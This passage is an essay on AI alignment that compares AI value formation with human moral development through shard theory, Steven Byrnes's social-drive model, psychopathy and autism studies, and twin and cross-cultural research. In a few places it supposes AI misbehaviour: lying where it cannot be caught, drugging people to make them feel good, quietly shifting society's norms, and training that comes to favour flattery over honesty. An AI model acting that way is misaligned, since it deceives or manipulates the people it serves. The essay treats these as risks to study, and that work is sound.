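On the AXRP podcast in 2023, Pope gave a bolder reason to study people. He thought the best way to align an AI was to have its values form, as far as possible, through the same underlying process as human values.

Pope explained this with an analogy to copying a painting. Someone who wants a replica can print a photograph of the original or have a painter copy it by hand. The print will match the colors more exactly. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, the painted copy will have some of it and the print will have none. Nobody has a full list of what matters in human values, so Pope favors copying the process, which may preserve things that nobody thought to specify.

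Filan pointed out that a camera gives much finer control than most people have with a brush. Pope agreed that the analogy fails on this point. In his view, deep learning is already the painter, and no working alternative corresponds to the camera.

The painting argument works only if developers copy enough of the process. The painter's version has the right texture because the painter also uses paint. Pope considers prediction and reward to be the core of human learning. On this view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and rewards then direct what it has learned. Language models are trained in a similar way, first to predict text and later with feedback. But the unknown parts of human values could depend on unknown parts of the human process. A developer who copies only prediction and reward might then lose those parts of human values, which copying was supposed to preserve.

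### Does the architecture matter?

In shard theory, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that certain situations activate. For example, a baby who has enjoyed sweet juice may develop a juice shard that makes it reach for juice when it sees a pouch. Lawrence Chan writes in his summary of the theory, *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), that shard theorists sometimes also claim that value formation is relatively independent of architecture. On this view, a large enough transformer and a large enough convolutional network should end up with similar values if they receive the same data in the same order.

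If this were true, different learning biases would be a much weaker objection. LawrenceC called it "very controversial", since many machine learning researchers think networks need particular built-in biases to develop human-like values.

Pope's case that human learning is the best evidence available rests on the influence of data. On the AXRP podcast, he described an experiment in which a network learned to tell whether points on a plane lay inside a circle. Researchers examined how small changes to the network's weights would affect its answers. Most changes made the whole circle larger or smaller, and few changed the answer for only a single point. The training data had given the network a bias toward circles. Pope concluded that data determine inductive biases to a very great extent, so architecture and optimizer can't determine them that strongly.

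The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. It showed that data can create a bias, but it didn't compare the effect of data with the effect of architecture. Pope later added more direct evidence from a study in which image classifiers with different architectures learned the same images in a similar order. But this is weak evidence that different architectures would learn similar values.

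Filan also pointed out that if data determine the biases, children and language models should differ a great deal, because children don't learn by predicting the next word of academic papers. Pope partly agreed, but he saw surprising regularities across kinds of data. For example, language models can learn to classify images converted into text. His main example was that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, although they grow up with very different sensory data and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. He said the same of people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth.

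Pope exaggerates when he calls the behavior of people with one hemisphere pretty much identical to everyone else's, since losing a hemisphere usually leaves weakness on one side of the body and a reduced field of vision. Still, both examples suggest that moral learning can survive large changes in data or brain structure. They can't show how much it depends on human genes, human bodies and growing up with other people, because the people in both examples had all of these and a network has none.

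LawrenceC cited networks that learned modular addition as evidence against architecture independence. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and networks can do it by combining waves of different frequencies. A small transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler kind of network with about as many weights used up to 50. The transformer's frequencies also varied with its random starting weights, even with the same training data. The result shows that architecture affects how a network computes its answers, but not that the networks would give different answers outside their training, let alone learn different values.

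LawrenceC said he was quite confused about the question. He also suspected that future AI systems would mostly combine large transformers in new ways, and that these combinations might affect the systems' values more than the differences between existing architectures do.

Some of the dispute comes from how broadly people read the claim. In a later forum thread, a critic imagined a human with a dog's brain, who would surely grow up with different values. A defender agreed, explaining that the claim holds only for learners with the same abilities and reward signals. Deafness, for example, should affect a person's values the same way whether the cause is in the ear or the brain.

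This version is easier to believe but much less useful against the objection, because nobody expects AI developers to reproduce human reward signals exactly, and an AI's abilities already differ from a person's in many ways. Giving data so much influence also carries a danger. Pope relies here on singular learning theory, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their warning about shortcuts on the same theory.

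### Power and trust

Even a perfect copy of human value formation might not be good enough for a very powerful AI. One commenter on Turner's essay argued that people treat each other decently partly because they have roughly equal power. People often treat animals far worse, and animals have much less power. A person who had held absolute power from birth, and had learned that destroying the opposition solves any conflict, would probably not care much about others.

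The commenter also described how equality might produce decency. Strong and healthy people may fall ill and need help from others, so they have a reason to support the norm that everyone has equal worth. That norm may later come to cover those who never had any power. An AI that expected to stay powerful wouldn't have that reason to support it.

Defenders replied that many parents deeply love their children despite having enormous power over them, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay them. These cases show that people sometimes care about those with much less power, and the defenders wanted to find out what produces that concern. Turner thought the argument about power was relevant, but objected that it was itself only an analogy from people to AI, with no account of the mechanism. One defender conceded that a person with lifelong absolute power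 would probably turn out badly.

The loving parents and the vegans are weaker counterexamples than they look, because they grew up as ordinary people among equals and learned to care about others before they had power over anyone. For an AI, this would suggest paying attention to when it gains power as well as how much. Pope's reply to a similar worry has the same limit. He thinks that someone who loves dogs and suddenly gained vast power would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out, but that person came to love dogs before they had that power. He also admits that many people would ruin themselves through reckless changes to their own minds.

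The commenter on van Merwijk's post who trusted no human with AI's future powers also wanted AI to diverge from ordinary human beliefs and actions. Van Merwijk agreed that no human would be safe with such powers. But he pointed out that information about what is good seems to exist only in human brains, so people still have to get it from there.

Pope concludes from shard theory that prediction and reward can produce real values, so AI developers who use them aren't doomed from the start. He is more optimistic than that because human values seem stable and because of what he knows about deep learning. He also thinks developers needn't reproduce every human value, as long as the AI wants to remain good in the future. Still, he doesn't claim that copying the human process guarantees a good result. He told AXRP that shard theory can't rule out evil, because some humans are evil and the theory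 has to account for them.

### What the shard theorists did next

When Filan asked Pope why his group didn't try to raise an AI like a child, Pope answered that current training already resembles human learning closely. He thought most of the changes that would make it more brain-like were unimportant, and some were harmful. A person can think about moral philosophy, adopt an entirely different morality and show no outward sign of it. Pope preferred that GPT-4's weights changed only when its developers trained it on inputs and outputs they could inspect.

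He was working instead on automatic ways to compare the behavior of two versions of a model. If further training had made a model express an unexpected fondness for geese, his tools were meant to reveal it even though nobody had thought to test for it. Turner's team was also studying AI models directly, by altering the internal activity of language models to change what they wrote.

Turner later wrote that he had burned out before he got past the introductory material of shard theory. Further theory had begun to seem less important to him, especially since he hadn't yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion about AI systems that reason in writing before they act, one participant judged the theory incomplete in important ways but not wrong. They found it useful for describing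 current networks, but thought people's uses of it so far had probably caused more mistakes than progress.

The idea of learning from people has outlasted that work. Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes a research agenda with the equivalent of about four full-time staff. The agenda's reasoning is much like Turner's: humans learn trust, honesty and a willingness to accept correction, so if researchers understood how, they might get future AI systems to learn these too. One of the papers the entry lists tries to make machines represent images more like people do, which tests shared perception but not yet shared values.

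## The case that built-in rewards matter more than learning biases

A commenter told Chris van Merwijk that reward functions matter more than inductive biases, and gave high-functioning psychopaths as an example. They can understand and imitate the norms of the culture they grew up in, but they don't want to follow them.

The commenter was very probably Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. The comment matches the argument Byrnes makes under his own name in his writing on brain-like AI, meaning future systems that learn and choose actions roughly the way a brain does.

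The commenter also gave a milder example from his own childhood. His parents considered illegal music downloads theft, and he understood their rule well enough to hide his use of Napster from them. If children learn mostly from their peers, as he thought, they may learn little except secrecy from a rule that only adults hold. This is rule B from the nursery school, but a child can arrive at it without an unusual prior, by caring more about what friends think.

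### Learning and steering

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns during a person's life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes determine its wiring in detail. It produces the rewards that make eating good when a person is hungry and make pain bad.

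In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines three terms. A reward is a signal in the brain. Eating cheese causes some reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. An innate drive is the inborn circuit that sends the signal. A desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. World peace and a nap can both be desires in this sense. A desire fades if it stops predicting reward.

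On this account, two people with the same upbringing and the same ability to learn could end up with different desires because their steering subsystems reward different things. Some cognitive scientists would reject this division between learning and steering. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker, for example, to say that genes build in much more of the machinery for understanding the world.

### The salt-deprived rats

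If a brain has to learn its concepts, genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent them, so it is unclear how genes could make a person value any particular concept. An experiment on rats shows that genes can do something like this in a simple case.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to expect salt water when a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted the water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third lever signaled nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

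After at least 50 pairings of the lever with salt water, the researchers one night gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again without any salt water. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and gnawed it. They had never needed salt before, and water this salty had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the third lever.

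These rats could not have learned from past rewards to want the salt lever. They had learned only that the lever predicted a salty taste. Some inborn mechanism apparently made the prospect of that taste attractive once their bodies signaled a need for salt.

Similar results exist for places. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another. With both drinks removed, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Reversing which rats lacked sodium reversed their preferences.

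Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a mathematical model from earlier work. Without its term for later rewards, the model is

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the animal's bodily state. When the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose the learned value is −3 and the need for salt raises κ to 100. The cue's pull becomes −3 + 4.6, or +1.6, and the rat approaches a lever it used to avoid. Since the sugar lever became no more attractive, the boost must be specific to salt. The formula does not explain how the brain applies the boost to the right cues.

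In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem sends the steering subsystem predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to arrive. He had written about the experiment earlier in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), but has since marked that post as deprecated because of its mistakes. In his 2024 account, the lever triggers the same prediction whether or not the rat needs salt, but the need changes how the steering subsystem responds. Genes therefore only have to set up a predictor, which learns from the taste of salt which of the rat's thoughts tend to come before it. They don't have to locate the rat's concept of a lever.

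This mechanism has limits even in rats. Byrnes contrasts the salt study with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

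Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the difference. The lever withdrew after eight seconds and the salt water came immediately, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He thinks predictions about the body fade quickly over such delays. Robinson and Berridge discuss earlier studies in which rats failed to work out that salt had become valuable, and they put more weight on whether the animal has a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive.

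Salt may also be a special case. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, no other food is known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal depending on the state of its body. The results in rats therefore show that genes can give value to something an animal has learned to expect, but not that genes can do this for honesty or fairness.

### From salt to sympathy

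The tongue has receptors for salt, but no sense organ detects that a friend is unhappy. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, and that learned predictions extend the response to people who are out of sight. To show why such predictions are needed, he gives the example of a large spider. Just believing that one is nearby is unpleasant. If only the sight of it felt bad, a person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. Similarly, it can hurt to hear that a distant friend is ill.

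In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that one brain circuit produces four kinds of social reward, depending on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy and whether that someone is thinking about them.

| | The other person is not thinking about them | The other person is thinking about them |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: wanting the other to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting the other's liking and admiration |
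| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting the other to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

The circuit is hypothetical. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would register friends and enemies.

Even if the theory is right, Sympathy Reward does not always lead to kindness. People who feel bad about a friend's suffering can get relief by helping, but they can also look away or persuade themselves that the friend is fine. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward partly explains why people don't look away more often, since they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion. A developer who copied only Sympathy Reward could therefore get an AI that learned to ignore suffering.

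### London's norms or a list of rules

If motivation is the hard part, developers need to know what an AI should be motivated to do. The commenter on van Merwijk's post compared an AI that wants to follow London's cultural norms, whatever those are, with an AI that wants to follow 500 particular rules, such as speaking English and not licking strangers. Those rules are London's norms as the second AI understands them.

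If the list is wrong or London changes, the first AI has a reason to correct its understanding, while the second would keep following the old rules.

The commenter thought an AI with the first motivation would not find the norms too hard to learn. People can learn Bedouin culture by growing up in it, by moving there as adults or, to a lesser extent, from books and videos. If the same knowledge can be learned in many ways, an AI's learning biases matter less than whether it is motivated to learn.

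Van Merwijk replied that anyone who built such an AI would already have solved the value learning problem. To him, the whole problem was how to build an agent whose objective pointed to human values. The commenter disagreed, because he used "value learning" to mean watching people and figuring out what they want. He thought developers who managed to create the first motivation would have made great progress without doing that work, and the AI would hopefully do it for them.

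Much of this dispute is about what to call the problem. The first motivation makes the AI care about human values but leaves it to learn what they are. Both men thought creating this motivation would be a major achievement.

But it would still leave some problems. Londoners disagree about many norms, and some of their norms may be bad. An AI could also make London's norms easier to follow by changing them. In a 2026 post on reward design, Byrnes similarly imagined an AI that respects society's norms while gradually shifting them toward what it wants. He also wrote that he doesn't know how to take a complicated goal described in words and make it the driving motivation of a brain-like AI. Salt is an easier target because the tongue can detect it, whereas no sensor can detect whether an action fits London's norms.

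### People who know the rules but don't care

Byrnes's example of psychopathy can be checked against research. Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes lack of remorse, shallow emotion and manipulation of others. Many studies assess it with a 20-item checklist, usually with a cutoff of 30 points out of 40. Lack of empathy is only one item, so a person can meet the cutoff without it.

In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients. He asked them whether various acts would still be wrong if the rules allowed them. Most people say that hitting someone would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopathic patients tended to treat both kinds of act as wrong regardless of the rules. Blair took this as a sign that they did not grasp the difference, but they may also have been trying to look good.

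Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to rule this out in 2012 by telling 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

The title of a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, sums up Byrnes's position. They found that 14 psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies, Julia Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits differed slightly in moral judgment, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. Such small differences in judgment seem unlikely to explain the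 large differences in conduct. That supports Byrnes, although the dilemmas measure what people say about right and wrong, not what they feel.

The missing concern is also hard to measure. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* reports that measurements such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity cast doubt on the usual view that psychopaths are emotionally deficient, and perhaps on the category of psychopathy itself. If psychopaths feel more than is usually thought, they may differ from other people less in their inborn responses than in how they act on them.

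### Callous children and their parents

Psychologists study related traits in children, called callous-unemotional traits, which include little guilt and little concern for others' feelings. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Britain to estimate the heritability of these traits. Heritability is the share of differences within a population that goes with genetic differences. They estimated it at 67% for very high levels of the traits. For antisocial behavior, they estimated it at 81% in children who were also callous and 30% in those who weren't.

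These figures fit the idea that the children differ in inborn rewards. But genes could also affect how the children learn or what they notice, and this kind of twin study can't separate these possibilities.

Studies of parenting give more direct evidence about transfer because they show how different children respond to a similar upbringing. Jane Wootton and colleagues (1997) studied 166 children aged 6 to 13. Ineffective parenting was associated with more behavior problems only in children without marked callous-unemotional traits. Children with those traits had many problems however they were parented. David Hawes and Mark Dadds (2005) trained the parents of 56 boys aged 4 to 8. Boys with more callous traits benefited as much as the others when their parents learned to reward good behavior, but they responded less to time-outs, which seemed to upset them less.

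Psychologists have often described such children as unable to learn from punishment. Byrnes suggests that a child may learn normally but not find the supposed punishment unpleasant. The difference matters to AI developers because they would address a learning failure with a better learner or clearer lessons, but an ineffective punishment with a different reward.

Parents could still make a difference under either explanation. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children and found that those whose biological mothers reported severe antisocial behavior tended to be more callous at 27 months, even though the children had little contact with these mothers. But this link was weaker when adoptive mothers gave more praise and other positive reinforcement. In 2018, Rebecca Waller and colleagues compared 227 pairs of identical twins and found that the twin who received harsher, less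 warm parenting was usually the more callous one, though parents may be less warm toward a child who is already callous.

### Autism as a comparison

If built-in rewards matter more than learning biases, people who learn about others in an unusual way should still care about them. Autism offers an imperfect test of this. Many autistic people find it harder to infer what others are thinking, at least on standard tests.

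Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including autistic boys, boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with other conduct problems. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what people were thinking but reported less concern for victims. The autistic boys had trouble working out what people were thinking but reported about as much concern for victims as the comparison group.

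This is probably the best human evidence for Byrnes's position, because it separates knowing from caring in both directions. But it relies partly on the boys' own reports, and the groups were small. An unusual way of understanding people can also change particular moral judgments. In a 2011 study by Joseph Moran and colleagues, 13 autistic adults blamed people more for accidental harm than non-autistic adults did, apparently because they gave less weight to innocent intentions.

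Researchers also disagree about what autism changes. Coralie Chevallier and colleagues argued in 2012 that autistic people find social contact less rewarding, which would make autism partly a difference in reward. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar replied that many autistic people say they want social contact, and that others misread their behavior as a lack of interest. Damian Milton has pointed out that non-autistic people often misunderstand autistic people too, so social difficulties may come partly from a mismatch between the two groups.

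Psychopathy also involves more than a difference in reward. In research summarized in PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, emotional traits such as callousness weakened the effect of punishments, especially painful ones, but left learning from rewards relatively intact. Antisocial traits led people to treat the world as more volatile and unpredictable, which is a learning bias. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, also warn that these learning tasks can't directly show whether psychopathic offenders reason badly about how to get what they want, because the results may depend on what the offenders are aware of during the task.

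### What developers would have to copy

On Byrnes's view, whether human research is useful to AI developers depends on whether their AI has rewards like ours. If psychologists found that warm praise makes children more honest, the effect would probably depend on children enjoying praise from people they like. A developer whose AI has a comparable reward can reasonably expect a similar effect and test for it. If the AI is rewarded only for passing automatic tests, praise doesn't reward it, and the finding could mislead the developer. Rewards would then be a large part of the machinery that Yudkowsky accused his opponents of leaving out.

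This is more hopeful than an objection based on architecture alone, since developers choose the reward. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* therefore proposes reverse-engineering the inborn reactions behind human morality. But in his 2026 post he would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, and he sees problems even with the other two, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip to make them feel good. Approval Reward could counteract this by making the AI proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes.

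Byrnes is unsure how robust such pride would be. He writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but that a sufficiently capable AI might find lies nobody could ever catch. He still thinks some motives of this kind can survive great differences in power, though only in certain setups. He also warns that human drives have always operated in human bodies and cultures and at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behavior in an AI.

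The position applies less well to today's language models than to the brain-like systems Byrnes mainly has in mind. He credits current models' mostly acceptable behavior to their imitation of human text. A model that has learned kindness from text won't necessarily behave like a psychopath just because it lacks human social drives. But Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence.

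### Where reward and bias overlap

Byrnes's claim depends on reward and inductive bias being separate enough to compare. They are separate in his picture of the brain, where different regions handle learning and steering. But it can be impossible to tell from a trained language model's behavior whether reward or inductive bias produced it.

Post-training, the later training that shapes a pretrained model's conduct, often combines a reward with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. For any two answers, the ideal result of this training is

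log odds after training = log odds before training + difference in reward / β

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that training with this penalty has the form of Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and reward in place of evidence.

Suppose a pretrained model favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 4:1. Raters give flattery one extra point of reward, and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model favors flattery by about 1.8:1. A second model starts at even odds and gets only 0.3 extra points for flattery, but it also ends up at about 1.8:1. The first model needed a larger reward to reach the same odds because it started with a stronger bias toward honesty.

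The reward can also contain a learning bias. Developers often train a separate network to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward, so what gets rewarded depends partly on how that network generalizes. And a reward can only reinforce answers that the model produces, which depend on the model's earlier training.

The distinction between built-in rewards and learning biases is still useful, even though the two overlap. Unlike researchers who study children, developers can give two copies of the same pretrained model different rewards, or train two different models with the same reward, and compare the results.

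## What genetic and cultural variation in human ethics shows

Chris van Merwijk answered the objection from learning biases by saying that genes still allow a lot of variability in ethics. Twin research bears on this claim. Psychologists can't copy a child and give the two copies different rewards, but identical twins are the closest thing to such copies, and researchers have studied them for decades to learn why people differ in their values.

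The reply can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a single human genome is compatible with many ethical outcomes, so learning must play a large part in forming values. On the second, people differ in their genes, and so presumably a little in their learning biases, yet most of them acquire workable ethics, so value learning must tolerate some difference in bias.

Strong genetic effects on values would count against tolerance, because they would mean that small inborn differences can change what a person comes to care about. Large differences between cultures would support flexibility, but they would be only partly encouraging for a developer who wants one particular outcome.

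### What heritability measures

The simplest way to estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences within a population that is due to genes, is the geneticist Douglas Falconer's formula. It compares identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people.

Suppose that growing up together makes both kinds of twins alike to the same degree. The correlation between identical twins is then the genetic share plus the share that comes from their common surroundings. For fraternal twins, it is half the genetic share plus the same contribution from surroundings. Subtracting one correlation from the other leaves half the genetic share, so

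genetic share = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

shared environment = identical correlation − genetic share

everything else = 1 − identical correlation

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, genes account for 40% of the differences and shared environment for 10%. The other 50% comes from everything else, including experiences that only one twin had, chance, and measurement error.

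*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports twin correlations for self-transcendence, roughly a person's sense of belonging to something larger. The correlation was 0.51 for 423 identical pairs and 0.31 for 408 fraternal pairs. Genes accounted for an estimated 40% of the variation in scores, and shared environment for 11%. For cooperativeness, which is closer to ethics, the estimates were 38% and 21%.

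A heritability of 40% for kindness means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in kindness among the people studied, not that 40% of a person's kindness comes from genes. That percentage can change when people's surroundings change. Suppose genetic differences contribute 40 units of variation and everything else contributes 60. If homes and schools became so varied that the 60 rose to 120, heritability would fall to 40/160, or 25%, with no change in anyone's genes. A twin study in one country therefore puts no limit on how different people's values could be in another.

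### Twin studies of values

*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with their parents. Participants read short descriptions of people with various aims, such as helping others or being in charge, and rated how much they resembled each person.

For benevolence, the correlations were 0.50 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins of the same sex. Falconer's formula gives a genetic share of 66% and an impossible shared-environment share of −16%. A gap this large between the correlations suggests that some genes affect benevolence only in combination, since identical twins share all such combinations and other relatives share few. Kandler and colleagues used a fuller model that allowed for this and estimated the heritability of benevolence at 40%. The average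 across eight values was 26%, or 37% after correcting for measurement error. Heritability was highest for achievement, at 47%, and zero for security.

The non-genetic influence of parents' values on their children's explained only about 1% of the differences. The largest part, 65%, came from measurement error and experiences that twins did not share. But the genetic figures may include some effects of upbringing. If adults treat a child more warmly because the child is kind, and this makes the child kinder, the extra kindness shows up as genetic in a twin study.

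*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, reports heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7% and generally weaker effects of shared environment. The range covers only statistically significant estimates, so it leaves out the lowest ones.

Results for moral foundations are less consistent. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, traces moral judgment to at least five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In 2016, Kevin Smith and colleagues reported that these concerns were neither heritable nor stable over time in a sample of Australian twins. Haidt objected on his website, The Righteous Mind, that the study's first questionnaire was so short and poor that it measured almost nothing. A later reanalysis deliberately favored heritability but still found that genes explained at most 24%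 of the variation, and models without any genetic influence fit the answers just as well.

Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, came to the opposite conclusion. They ran two twin studies with a total sample of 2,020 and reported strong heritability for all five foundations. Their statistical model estimates what related answers have in common, which reduces the effect of noise in individual questions.

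Moral dilemmas have given steadier results than questionnaires about moral foundations. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* found consistent evidence of genetic influence on people's answers to them. A more recent Australian study by Timothy Bates (summarized in PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*) separated two parts of utilitarian thinking. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's welfare, and 42% for instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent, so someone genetically inclined toward the first need not be inclined toward the second.

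Researchers have studied political attitudes in this way since the 1980s. *Missing compared to what?* describes one early project, in which Martin and colleagues combined Australian twins' answers to fifty questions into a single conservatism score. In 2005, John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated that genes accounted for 43% of the differences in overall conservatism among American twins, and shared environment for 22%. For party identification, the figures were 14% and 41%. Genes seem to affect people's general outlook more than which group they join, which makes sense because no gene could have evolved in response to a particular political party.

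These findings only partly support tolerance. Children with different genes end up with somewhat different values, but most of them differ in emphasis, such as how highly they rank achievement. Inborn differences may matter much more at the extreme, as the high heritability of marked callous-unemotional traits suggests.

### Lower estimates from DNA

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA, and the results are usually lower than those from twin studies. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* reports that the heritability of height is 45% when estimated from DNA and 70–80% when estimated from twins. For behavioral problems, the estimates are 6% from DNA and 58% from twins.

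Standard DNA methods miss rare genetic variants, which explains part of the gap and means that 6% is probably too low. But twin estimates may be too high, because identical twins may be treated more alike than fraternal twins and some models count culture passed down in families as genetic inheritance.

Comparisons within families avoid much of this confusion. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so genetic differences between siblings don't reflect differences in their parents' income or religion. In 2022, Laurence Howe and colleagues analyzed data on 178,086 siblings and found that the associations between genetic variants and educational attainment were about half as strong within families as in the general population, while those for height shrank much less. Social surroundings affect moral values as well as educational attainment.

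There is less evidence on values themselves. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, found that a polygenic score for neuroticism, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, was related to people's whole pattern of values. They did not compare siblings, so family background might explain some of the relationship. Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) did, and found that siblings with higher polygenic scores for education and cognitive performance tended to have more socially liberal views, which suggests that genes have some influence on political outlook.

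Lower heritability estimates strengthen the case for tolerance, since they mean a child's values depend less on inborn differences. But they are little help in working out how to teach values, because nobody knows what causes most of the remaining differences. If the causes are largely chance events and friendships that differ between siblings, there may be no method of upbringing to copy.

### One genome, many moralities

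Twin studies mostly compare people who live in the same society, but support for the flexibility reading has to come from comparisons between societies. Most human genetic variation lies within populations, so when societies differ greatly in ethics, culture is a more likely cause than genes.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer the minimum. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on games that anthropologists had run in 15 small-scale societies. People did not behave this way in any of them.

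However, offers varied greatly between societies. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, and 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders almost never rejected a low offer. Some Au and Gnau people in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half, probably because a large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. An individual's age, sex or wealth predicted little about their offer.

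Some of this variation may reflect what the players thought the game was about. In a related game, players contribute to a common pot, and the Orma of Kenya compared it to their village collections for schools and roads. They may have been applying a rule for such collections rather than a general view of fairness.

In 2013, Bailey House and colleagues showed when in childhood such differences appear. They had 326 children aged 3 to 14 make choices about sharing in six societies, including families in Los Angeles and Aka foragers in central Africa. When the children could share without giving anything up, they became more generous with age, in similar ways across the six societies. But when sharing required a sacrifice, generosity fell in every society as children approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as the children became more like the adults around them.

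In a 2020 study of eight societies, House and colleagues also told children which choice was right. Children's responsiveness to this information developed similarly in all eight, at about the age when their choices began to differ between societies. Children everywhere seem ready to adopt a norm, even though its content varies from place to place.

This supports flexibility, but in a form that Yudkowsky could accept. He argued that no learner absorbs a culture without certain inborn machinery, and a readiness to follow norms that develops on the same schedule in eight societies looks like part of that machinery.

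There is also evidence of moral universals. In a 2019 paper, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral views of seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

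A count like this can't show how people rank these goods when they conflict, or whom they include in their group. Slaveholders, for example, could praise courage and fair dealing among themselves. Societies also judge the same act by different standards. Clark Barrett and colleagues found in 2016 that people in ten societies differed in how much weight they gave a wrongdoer's intentions, and that people on the Fijian island of Yasawa gave them rather little.

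Moral foundations theory offers one way to combine the two sets of findings. In this theory, genes supply a "first draft" of the moral mind and cultural learning revises it, as *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* describes. But societies may also arrive at similar rules because they face similar problems, such as raising children and dividing food, and not because the rules are inborn. A language model could learn such rules from what people have written about those problems. If the agreement instead depends on inborn reactions, a model might learn the rules from text without gaining any reason to care about them. Comparisons between human societies can't separate these explanations, because people in all of them could share the same inborn reactions.

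### Miller's critique of shard theory

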